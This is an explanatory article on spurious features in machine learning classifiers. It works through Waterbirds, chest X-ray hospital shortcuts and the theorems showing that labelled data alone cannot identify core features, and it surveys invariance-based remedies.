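# What you need to know about spurious features to build a robust model

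## Spurious features, robustness and the levels of knowledge

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, for instance the label "waterbird" to a photograph. A training procedure fits it to examples with known labels, and the classifier can come to depend on any regularity in them. Some regularities come from the thing the label describes, but others come from where, when and how people collected the data, and these may not hold elsewhere. A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but may not when the model is used. A *core feature* is one whose relation to the label stays the same wherever the model is used. A model is *robust* to a spurious feature if it keeps working when that feature no longer correlates with the correct label.

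The standard teaching example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or forest. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird's body is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

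Chest X-rays provide a naturally occurring example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 radiographs from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The images contain traces of the hospital they came from, and a neural network trained to identify the source was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Those traces also predict disease, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The traces are a spurious feature, while the core feature is the signs of illness in the lungs.

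When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture did have a strong influence, and later summaries, such as the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), blame them. But cropping out the token would have left most of the evidence of the hospital in place.

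### A worked example with 1,000 photographs

A dataset of 1,000 photographs might contain 490 waterbirds on water, 10 waterbirds on land, 10 landbirds on water and 490 landbirds on land. Each of these four sets is a *group*, which consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. A *group label* is a note attached to a photograph that identifies its group.

Now take a classifier that looks only at the background. It answers "waterbird" whenever there is water. It gets both large groups entirely right and both small groups entirely wrong, so its average accuracy is

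0.49 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.49 × 100% = 98%.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and here it is 0%.

*Ordinary training*, which papers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Suppose the bird is too distant or too well hidden to recognise in a tenth of the photographs in every group. A classifier that uses only the bird is right on the 900 clear pictures and guesses on the other 100, so it scores about 95% in every group. A classifier that uses the bird when it is clear and the background otherwise gets 998 pictures right, so ordinary training favours it. It misses only the two hidden birds on the unusual background, one in each small group of ten.

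| What the classifier uses | Average accuracy on the 1,000 | Worst-group accuracy | Average if half the birds of each kind stand on each background | Average if only 2% of backgrounds match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 98% | 0% | 50% | 2% |
| Bird only | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Bird, and background where the bird is unclear | 99.8% | 90% | 95% | 90.2% |

Ordinary training ranks the three classifiers by the table's first column of figures, so it puts the mixed classifier first and the background classifier above the one that uses only the birds. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) explains that minimising average error leads a predictor to use every feature that is informative on average, whether or not its relation to the label is stable. The mixed classifier is the best of the three as long as the backgrounds keep matching. Problems arise under a *distribution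 shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The last two columns show two such shifts.

Suppose 500 of the photographs came from a coastal reserve, where 99% of backgrounds match the bird, and 500 from an inland one, where 97% do. Each reserve is an *environment*, a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. A hospital, a scanner or a year can also define an environment. Sorting data by environment requires knowing only where each example came from, while sorting it into groups requires knowing what the spurious feature is.

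Real networks behave much like the mixed classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures, only 56 of which show a waterbird on land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It classified every training picture correctly, because a network of that size can memorise a few dozen exceptions. When they stopped ordinary training early, before the network could fit everything, worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% and average accuracy was 93.8%, close to the behaviour of the pure background classifier. They also found a gap in text. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another was right 82.5% of the time on average and 65.7% in the worst group. Words like "never" are common in the contradictory pairs.

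There is a second reason why training often favors the spurious feature even where the core feature would do. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a network tends to pick up whichever feature is simpler to learn, such as a patch of blue rather than the shape of a bill, or whichever predicts the label with less noise in the data at hand.

### Why a test set from the same source does not reveal the problem

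Developers usually shuffle their data, set part of it aside and test the model on that part. This can detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not reliance on spurious features, because the backgrounds also match in 98% of the examples set aside. The background classifier therefore scores about 98% on them too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with drawings of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A model could therefore solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules do well on new pictures made the same way, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart. A simple network trained on the drawings used position, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing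 once the shapes could appear anywhere.

A similar fault went unnoticed for years in a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers with excellent test scores on it. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and one classifier relied mainly on that tag to recognize horses. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the classifier's evidence for a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

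The X-ray study measures how much a same-source test can overstate a model's performance. Zech and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives 0.861 on the two-hospital test. When they tested the same network within one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

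The Indiana images contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the hospitals labelled their images differently, so the drop to 0.815 could have several causes. A further experiment addressed much of this doubt by varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two training hospitals. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. As the spurious feature became stronger, the network scored higher on the two hospitals and lower in Indiana. With equal rates, it scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

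Later studies found the same pattern. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and using a dataset from a single region did not reduce the loss. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several network designs and found that the loss depended more on the training and test datasets than on the design. Newer general-purpose models may still have the problem. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) measured how much 18 public models overlap in which chest X-rays they represent as similar. The overlap depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how models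 arrange images, not what they diagnose.

Chest X-rays have other possible spurious features besides the hospital. *RoentMod* lists age, sex and body size, which a network can infer from the image, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, 2025) examined what a patient's history already suggested before the X-ray, and found that models do worse when that history no longer correlates with the diagnosis.

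A test set from the same source can expose a spurious feature only if someone names the feature and scores each group separately. In the bird example, that means scoring the 20 exceptions apart from the other 980 pictures. Even then the figures are rough, since one mistake in a group of ten pictures changes its accuracy by ten points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as a serious practical obstacle, because developers also choose between models using data with the same skew and just as few exceptions.

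### One problem under several names

Separate groups of researchers have studied this problem using different terms. Geirhos and colleagues call it *shortcut learning*, where a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Lapuschkin and colleagues use the name *Clever Hans*, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. Statisticians speak of *confounding* when a third factor influences two others and so makes them correlated. For example, the hospital affects both how an X-ray looks and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Other researchers call core features semantic, stable or invariant, and spurious features nuisance or unstable.

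A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. The second horse classifier was trained on the same tagged photographs but did not learn the shortcut, because it based its answers on the horse and rider.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. But when Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 65 machine learning papers in a first round for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, they found very few that used causal theory to explain what they meant by the term. Waterbirds do live near water, and the background would be the core feature if the task were to classify habitats. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task and on where the model will be used.

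### Six levels of knowledge

Someone has to supply that information, because labelled examples alone cannot. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that without further knowledge, no training method can guarantee better-than-chance performance under every such shift. This knowledge comes in very different forms, which the table orders by how explicitly somebody knows what the model should ignore.

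| Level | What somebody knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rule exact enough to build into the model | A bird's position in the picture does not change its species, so the designer picks a network that treats all positions alike |
| 2 | A named feature, recorded for each example | The dataset has a column for the background of each photograph, or for the hospital behind each X-ray |
| 3 | No complete rule or record, but an expert can judge cases | A radiologist sees which parts of an image drove a prediction and marks the metal token as irrelevant |
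| 4 | An assumption that whatever differs between measurements is irrelevant | Two microscopes image similar tissue from one patient, and nobody lists how the pictures differ |
| 5 | An assumption about how models learn shortcuts | The photographs that a briefly trained model gets wrong are probably those with the unusual background |
| 6 | Nothing beyond the labelled examples | A folder of photographs, each marked "waterbird" or "landbird" |

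The stars and moons illustrate level 1. The network that used position treated every pixel separately. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken that shortcut. Moving a shape is an example of a *symmetry*, a known transformation that should leave the answer unchanged or change it in a known way. *Symmetry constrained machine learning* (2018) names mirror reflection, zooming and some rotation as further candidates for image recognition.

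At level 4, the knowledge often takes the form of *invariant pairs*. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025), the source of the microscope example, describes these as two inputs meant to share the relevant content but differ in things that should not affect the prediction. Data from several environments also belong at this level, if we assume that a relation that changes from hospital to hospital should not be trusted.

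The levels are ordered by how explicit the knowledge is, not by how good it is. An explicit rule can be wrong for the task. For example, a mirrored photo of a bird still shows the same bird, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side. A vague assumption at level 4, meanwhile, may cover scanner effects that no expert would have thought to name.

Real projects mix levels. A hospital team might record the scanner for every image, ask a radiologist to review the unusual cases, and hold out one site's data for the final test. Some methods also mix levels, though less obviously. Puli and colleagues point out that Just Train Twice, a well-known method that relies on a level 5 assumption, trains without group labels but needs them to choose its settings.

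The scale also connects separate lines of research. Designers of network architectures study symmetries, researchers on group robustness work with recorded features, and those on explanation methods draw on expert judgment. Researchers on invariant learning compare environments, while those on simplicity bias study what networks learn first. Delzer and Bender observe that these communities share a goal but mostly cite their own members, so someone who starts from one of the names above may never find a method that fits the knowledge they have.

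## Why labelled examples alone are not enough

A developer at level 6 has labelled examples and no other information about which features are spurious. Several groups of researchers have proved that this is not enough to build a robust model, however many examples there are and whatever the training method. Each proof describes two worlds that produce exactly the same data but have different core features. A model that is robust in one world fails in the other, and the developer cannot tell from the data which world they are in.

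### Two worlds behind one dataset

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each item has two features and a label, all either 0 or 1. The items could be handwritten zeros and ones in red or green, with the digit's shape as the first feature and its colour as the second. The labels are split evenly between 0 and 1. The third column of the table gives the share of the data in which each feature matches the label.

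| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of the data | If shape is core | If colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.6375 | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 |
| yes | no | 0.1125 | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 |
| no | yes | 0.2125 | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 |
| no | no | 0.0375 | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 |

In an example we call the shape world, a coin flip decides the shape, and the label copies the shape 75% of the time. The colour then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Each environment supplies half the data, so colour matches the label 85% of the time overall.

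In the colour world, the coin flip decides the colour, and the label copies the colour 85% of the time. The shape then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, an average of 75%.

In both worlds the spurious feature depends only on the label. So once the label is fixed, whether one feature matches it is independent of whether the other does, and the chance of each combination is the product of the two features' probabilities. The last two columns contain the same products in a different order, so the two worlds give identical data.

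The difference between the worlds is visible only when the environments are kept apart:

| | Shape world, environment 1 | Shape world, environment 2 | Colour world, environment 1 | Colour world, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Colour matches label | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

Someone who knew where each picture came from would see that the 75% for shape stays constant in the shape world, while the 85% for colour stays constant in the colour world. Pooling the pictures hides this difference, because both worlds average 75% for shape and 85% for colour.

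Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this result beyond the chosen numbers to any joint distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments, provided that the joint probability of the spurious features and the label is not zero. For any such distribution, a different division into core and spurious features generates exactly the same data, and at least one feature that was spurious becomes core.

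The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in any order. In the simplest case, with one core feature, it can be written as

P(core, spurious, label) = P(spurious) × P(label | spurious) × P(core | label, spurious).

The right-hand side, read from left to right, describes another way to generate the data. It first draws the old spurious feature, then draws a label according to how often each label occurs with that feature. Finally, it draws the old core feature according to how often each of its values occurs with that combination of spurious feature and label. The data have the same distribution as before, but the label is now generated from the old spurious feature. If there are several core features, Lin and colleagues swap only one of them.

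The theorem guarantees that a second world exists, but not that it is plausible. For Waterbirds, the background would come first in that world, the label would follow from it, and the bird would be added last. This is absurd as an account of bird species, but we can reject it only because we know what "waterbird" means, which is not in the dataset.

### No method can guarantee better than chance

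Puli and colleagues turn the same idea into a statement about accuracy. They consider families of settings. Within each family, the core feature always has the same relation to the label, while the spurious feature's relation to the label varies across settings. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any learning algorithm, there is a family in which some predictor is 90% accurate in every setting, yet the algorithm, after training on data from one setting, does no better than a coin flip in another.

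The proof has two steps. The first constructs two families that no single predictor can handle both of. Each input has two positions, each holding −1 or 1, and the label is also −1 or 1. In family A, the first position holds the core feature, which matches the label 90% of the time in every setting. The second holds the spurious feature, which can match the label anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting. Family B swaps the positions of the two features.

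There are four possible inputs and two possible answers to each, so there are only 16 possible predictors. Puli and colleagues list them all and calculate their accuracy in the two most extreme settings of family A. Copying the first position is 90% accurate in both settings. Copying the second is 100% accurate in one and 0% in the other, and always giving the same answer is 50% accurate in both. Of the 16, only the predictor that copies the first position beats 50% in both settings. But in family B the first position holds the spurious feature, so this predictor is always wrong in one of that family's settings.

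The second step makes the two families indistinguishable in training. When the spurious feature also matches the label 90% of the time, both positions look alike, so this setting belongs to both families. An algorithm trained on data from this setting cannot determine which family it is in. The predictor it returns can beat chance in every setting of at most one family, and the other is the family the theorem requires.

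On data like the training data, four of the 16 predictors are exactly 90% accurate, and no other predictor does better. These four are the one that copies the first position, the one that copies the second, and two that give a fixed answer whenever the positions disagree. A developer therefore cannot use a test set from the same source to distinguish a predictor that will stay accurate from one that may fall to 0%.

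### The same methods on mirrored datasets

Lin and colleagues also tested real training methods on both of their worlds. For the shape world they used CMNIST, a standard benchmark of coloured handwritten digits. For the colour world they built MCOLOR, a mirrored dataset in which colour is the core feature and shape is the spurious one. In both test sets the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relies on it entirely would score about 10%.

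They compared three methods that get only the labelled pictures with one that also gets the environments:

- Ordinary training.
- LfF (learning from failure), which concentrates on the examples that a biased model gets wrong.
- EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), which uses a biased model to guess the environments.
- IRM (invariant risk minimization), which receives the true environments and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

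| Method | Given the environments? | CMNIST, training | CMNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the core feature alone | No, but told the core feature | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

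Each of the three methods without environments does badly on the dataset where the feature it relies on is spurious. Ordinary training and LfF rely mostly on colour in both datasets and so do badly on CMNIST, while EIIL relies on shape in both and does badly on MCOLOR. The training accuracies of these three methods barely differ between the datasets, as expected if the pooled data are the same. Only IRM switches from shape to colour, which it can do because it is given the environments.

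EIIL's results follow from its assumption that whatever feature the biased model learns to use is spurious. Colour is the better predictor in both pools, at 85% against 75%, so the biased model learns to use colour in both, and EIIL then discourages the final model from using it. This helps when the spurious feature is the stronger predictor, but hurts when the core feature is stronger.

A second experiment by Lin and colleagues fits this explanation. They simulated data in which the spurious feature became less reliable halfway through the simulated period, and measured accuracy in the worst of four test environments. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the spurious one about 85% on average, EIIL scored 16.8% and ordinary training 57.3%. When the core feature was right 80% of the time and the spurious one about 95%, EIIL scored 59.4% and ordinary training 7.6%.

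EIIL looks like a large improvement when tested only on CMNIST and seriously harmful when tested only on MCOLOR. Building a mirrored dataset is therefore a useful way to test a method that supposedly needs no extra knowledge. If the method succeeds on only one of the two datasets, the difference between them shows what it assumes.

Dividing the pooled data into groups does not solve the problem if the division is computed only from the inputs and labels, because such a division can make any feature look unstable. For example, suppose we put all the digits whose shape matches the label in one group and the rest in another. Shape would then be right 100% of the time in the first group and 0% in the second, even in the world where shape is the core feature. Lin and colleagues prove that unrestricted divisions of this kind violate a condition their own method requires. That method infers environments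 from side information, such as the time or place of each example.

### More data of the same kind

Collecting more examples, the usual remedy for a poor model, would not help a developer learn which feature is core. A larger sample reduces random error because its proportions lie closer to the true ones, but here the true proportions are 0.6375, 0.1125, 0.2125 and 0.0375 in both worlds. Ten million digits would only let the developer estimate these four numbers very precisely.

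Environment labels do not always solve this either. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a model in which the label is a noisy linear function of the core features and the environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious ones. They prove that if this shift is the same in every environment, the core features cannot be identified at any sample size. For example, knowing which of five hospitals each example came from does not help if all five use the same scanner in the same way.

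Once the environments differ, more examples help, and the number needed depends on how much the environments differ. Under some further conditions, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how far apart the environments are in their spurious features. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number required. Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations, in which raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features a method found from 20% to 100%. Going from 200 examples to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. The two comparisons started from different baselines, so they don't show exactly how many extra examples a given increase in γ is worth, but they support looking for a different source of data before enlarging the existing one.

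Data from a new environment can also help test whether a particular feature is spurious. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) presents a method that assumes the feature learned in training is spurious, but concedes that this may be false. The paper suggests checking the assumption by collecting a sample from another environment and testing whether the feature's relation to the label has changed. A change gives good grounds for rejecting the feature, but without one the feature could still be spurious, because the relation might still change in some other environment.

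Zhou and colleagues warn that finding the core features may take too long even when the data identify them. They prove this for certain constructed cases, assuming that a related search problem has no fast solution. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as trying every combination of features. This obstacle differs from the one in the ZIN example, where unlimited computing power would not help.

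### Related results on representations and random seeds

A developer might try to get around the problem by first learning a *disentangled representation* of the inputs. This describes each input by a list of numbers, where each number tracks one factor, such as an object's colour or position. If a network could learn such a representation from unlabelled pictures, the developer could delete the number that tracks the background.

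*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about both the models and the data, it is impossible to identify the independent factors behind a set of pictures from the pictures alone. There are infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that every new number depends on every original factor, while the distribution of pictures stays exactly the same. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent and both follow the standard bell curve, the same is true of (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A network trained only on the pictures therefore has no basis for preferring the original factors to the mixtures.

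This argument is the same as the one in ZIN, except that it doesn't involve labels. Labels add information about the task, but an example in ZIN shows that they don't add enough to identify which features are spurious.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. Settings that did best on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials, even with the same measure of success. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*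 (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another. So knowledge from outside the data may be needed both to train a model and to choose one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors with about the same accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, where using the spurious feature improves accuracy on such a test set. CMNIST has a structural conflict, because colour predicts the label better than shape does. Puli and colleagues' proof involves underspecification, because four predictors tie on its training data.

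D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in practice by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their average accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures.

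They found similar variation elsewhere:

- **Text.** They trained copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies' scores on the task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their associations of professions with women and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.
- **Genetics.** They built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, choosing different representatives from groups of closely correlated variants. The scores performed about equally well on British patients. How well a score did on them was only weakly related to how well it did on other patients, with a rank correlation of 0.135.
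- **Eye scans.** Ten models for diagnosing diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

These results are more encouraging than the impossibility theorems in one respect. If many models tie on the ordinary test, one of them may already be robust, and a developer could choose it without losing accuracy. But finding it takes further tests, and choosing those tests requires an idea of what might change. D'Amour and colleagues could test the effects of pixelation, gender and camera type because they had thought of them.

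### How far the argument reaches

The impossibility theorems describe the worst case. Puli and colleagues' theorem states that for every algorithm there is a family on which it fails, but the algorithm may still work on other families. An algorithm that always copies the first position is 90% accurate throughout family A, so it works well for anyone whose data come from that family. Similarly, ordinary training works well on MCOLOR and EIIL works well on CMNIST. Lin and colleagues think methods without environment labels do well in published experiments because their inductive biases suit the datasets their designers had in mind.

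The fall to chance level also depends on how extreme the shifts can be. Puli and colleagues allow the spurious feature's match rate to drop from 90% to zero. If a developer knew that it would never drop below 70%, copying either position would guarantee at least 70% accuracy in both families. The developer still couldn't tell which feature was core, but choosing the wrong one would reduce accuracy less. However, the developer would have to learn this limit from a source other than the training data.

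Researchers who want to avoid collecting more information usually add an assumption instead. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) does this for graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. In its example, the core part of the graph matches the label 80% of the time, while the spurious part matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. Both parts average 80%, so swapping them leaves the pooled data unchanged. The paper rules out such cases by assuming that environments differ in their spurious parts and that the same part, core or spurious, is the better predictor in every environment.

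Chen and colleagues write that this also resolves the ZIN counterexample, but the figures suggest that it is not enough by itself. Colour is the better predictor in both environments of both the shape world and the colour world, so the two worlds satisfy the assumptions and still give identical data. Chen and colleagues' method also requires a helper model that is sensitive to changes between environments, so the missing knowledge would have to come from that model.

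A broader reply is that real tasks are not worst cases. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this case in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* against older impossibility results called "no free lunch" theorems. According to one of these, every learning algorithm averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples if all possible ways of assigning two labels are equally likely. Goldblum and colleagues answer that nearly all of those assignments are random noise, while real data are highly structured. They measure this structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Real datasets have much shorter programs than random ones.

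They also argue, based on several experiments, that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and even untrained language models with random weights favoured them to some extent. If simple patterns are common in the world and networks are biased towards them, learning can succeed across many tasks without a special design for each.

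This is a good answer to the claim that learning from examples is hopeless in general, but a much weaker answer to the problem of spurious features. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a task on which a learner generalises poorly from test examples that come from outside the training distribution. Simplicity helps to explain why a network trained on many digits does well on more digits from the same source. In CMNIST, a network given ordinary training also does well on such digits, but its accuracy falls to 14.5% on the test set where the colours have changed.

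On this reply too, learning depends on a preference that fits the world. A preference for simple patterns often doesn't distinguish the core feature from the spurious one. Puli and colleagues' two families are mirror images of each other, so neither is simpler. Where one feature is simpler, it may well be the spurious one, like the patch of blue behind a waterbird. A developer who relies on simplicity therefore needs some reason to think the core feature is simpler.

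## Deciding whether a feature is really irrelevant

Since the data cannot settle which features are spurious, a developer has to start from a suspicion about the background, the hospital or a particular word. Before choosing a method from any of the six levels, it helps to ask four questions about the suspected feature:

1. If the feature changed and everything else stayed the same, would the right answer change?
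2. Will its relation to the label be different where the model is used?
3. Can anyone measure it?
4. Who knows enough to answer the other three?

A feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both, so each helps to predict the other. Lighting up the sea would not move the tide, but a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well, because the relation is stable.

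| | The relation to the label will hold in use | The relation may change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature alone leaves the right answer the same | The model can use it while the relation holds (moonlight, for tides) | The model should ignore it, or relearn its meaning in each setting (the hospital behind an X-ray) |
| Changing the feature alone can change the right answer | It is a core feature (the shape of a bird) | The model needs it, but together with its context (the word "not") |

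### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn question 1 into a definition. Let X be the input and Z the suspected feature, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

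For Waterbirds, this means the answer stays the same when someone pastes the same bird onto another background. This is easy to check for Waterbirds, but nobody can image a patient's lungs as they would have looked at another hospital. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that any invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. These conditions depend on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

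**The label causes the input.** Suppose a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text, and the suspected feature is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. An invariant predictor must then satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, meaning its predictions are independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. It may still predict higher ratings for comedies overall if comedies get higher ratings.

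**The input causes the label.** Suppose the model predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and the suspected feature is whether the review is positive. Readers vote after seeing the text, so the text influences the votes. The condition is then f(X) ⊥ Z, which means the predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews, without grouping the reviews by votes.

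The second condition assumes that a common cause links the feature and the label. For example, buyers of one kind of product might write warmer reviews and also vote more generously. If the link instead exists because the dataset's collectors selected reviews partly by sentiment and votes, and the association is purely spurious, the condition is again independence within each label.

An invariant predictor can use only the parts of the input that the feature does not influence. In the film example, those parts reflect the rating, which correlates with genre, so they also correlate with genre except among reviews with the same rating. In the helpfulness example, such a part might be the amount of detail, which is unrelated to sentiment across all reviews. But among reviews with many votes, some got them for their detail and others because their audience was generous. The warm reviews among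 these tend to be less detailed, so grouping reviews by votes creates a correlation between detail and sentiment.

Enforcing the wrong condition can greatly reduce accuracy. In the 1,000 bird photographs, the species determines what the picture shows, so the condition should hold within each species. Suppose a developer instead requires the same share of "waterbird" answers on water as on land. The true shares are 98% on water and 2% on land, so any classifier that meets this requirement gets at least 480 pictures wrong, which limits its accuracy to 52%. The classifier that uses only the bird is 95% accurate.

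*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) suggests testing the direction of cause by asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, so for that label the disease causes the image. It could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" if the dermatologist saw only the photograph, and in that case the image causes the label. The same images can therefore call for different conditions, depending on where the labels came from. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

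Testing even the right independence condition can rule out invariance but not confirm it. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) describes these conditions as one of the few testable consequences of invariance, and examines how much satisfying them reveals about whether a model is invariant. Suppose a mark appears at random in half of the bird pictures, and a classifier answers "waterbird" when a picture has either water and a mark or land and no mark. Its answers are independent of the background, but changing only the background flips every one of them.

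### Features that are needed but not enough

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature that researchers call "spurious" but that need different treatment. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to the sentiment, because replacing "Spielberg" leaves the sentiment unchanged. Negation words, however, can affect the label in natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence says that a sum compounds over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but removing "not" removes the contradiction.

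Joshi and colleagues separate the two with a pair of probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* concerns examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced.
- The *probability of sufficiency* concerns examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

The director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because plenty of sentences with "not" don't contradict anything. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, so both features count as spurious, but only the name is irrelevant.

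Forcing a model to ignore "not" is therefore a mistake, because the model would have to give the same answer to both versions of the sentence about the differential, and at least one answer would be wrong. Veitch and colleagues treat negation in a standard inference dataset as spurious. Joshi and colleagues object that the invariance results assume a purely spurious association, which they think is the less common case in language. Some researchers go further than Veitch and colleagues and propose that every correlation between a single language feature and the label is spurious. Eisenstein analyses this proposal in *Informativeness and Invariance*.

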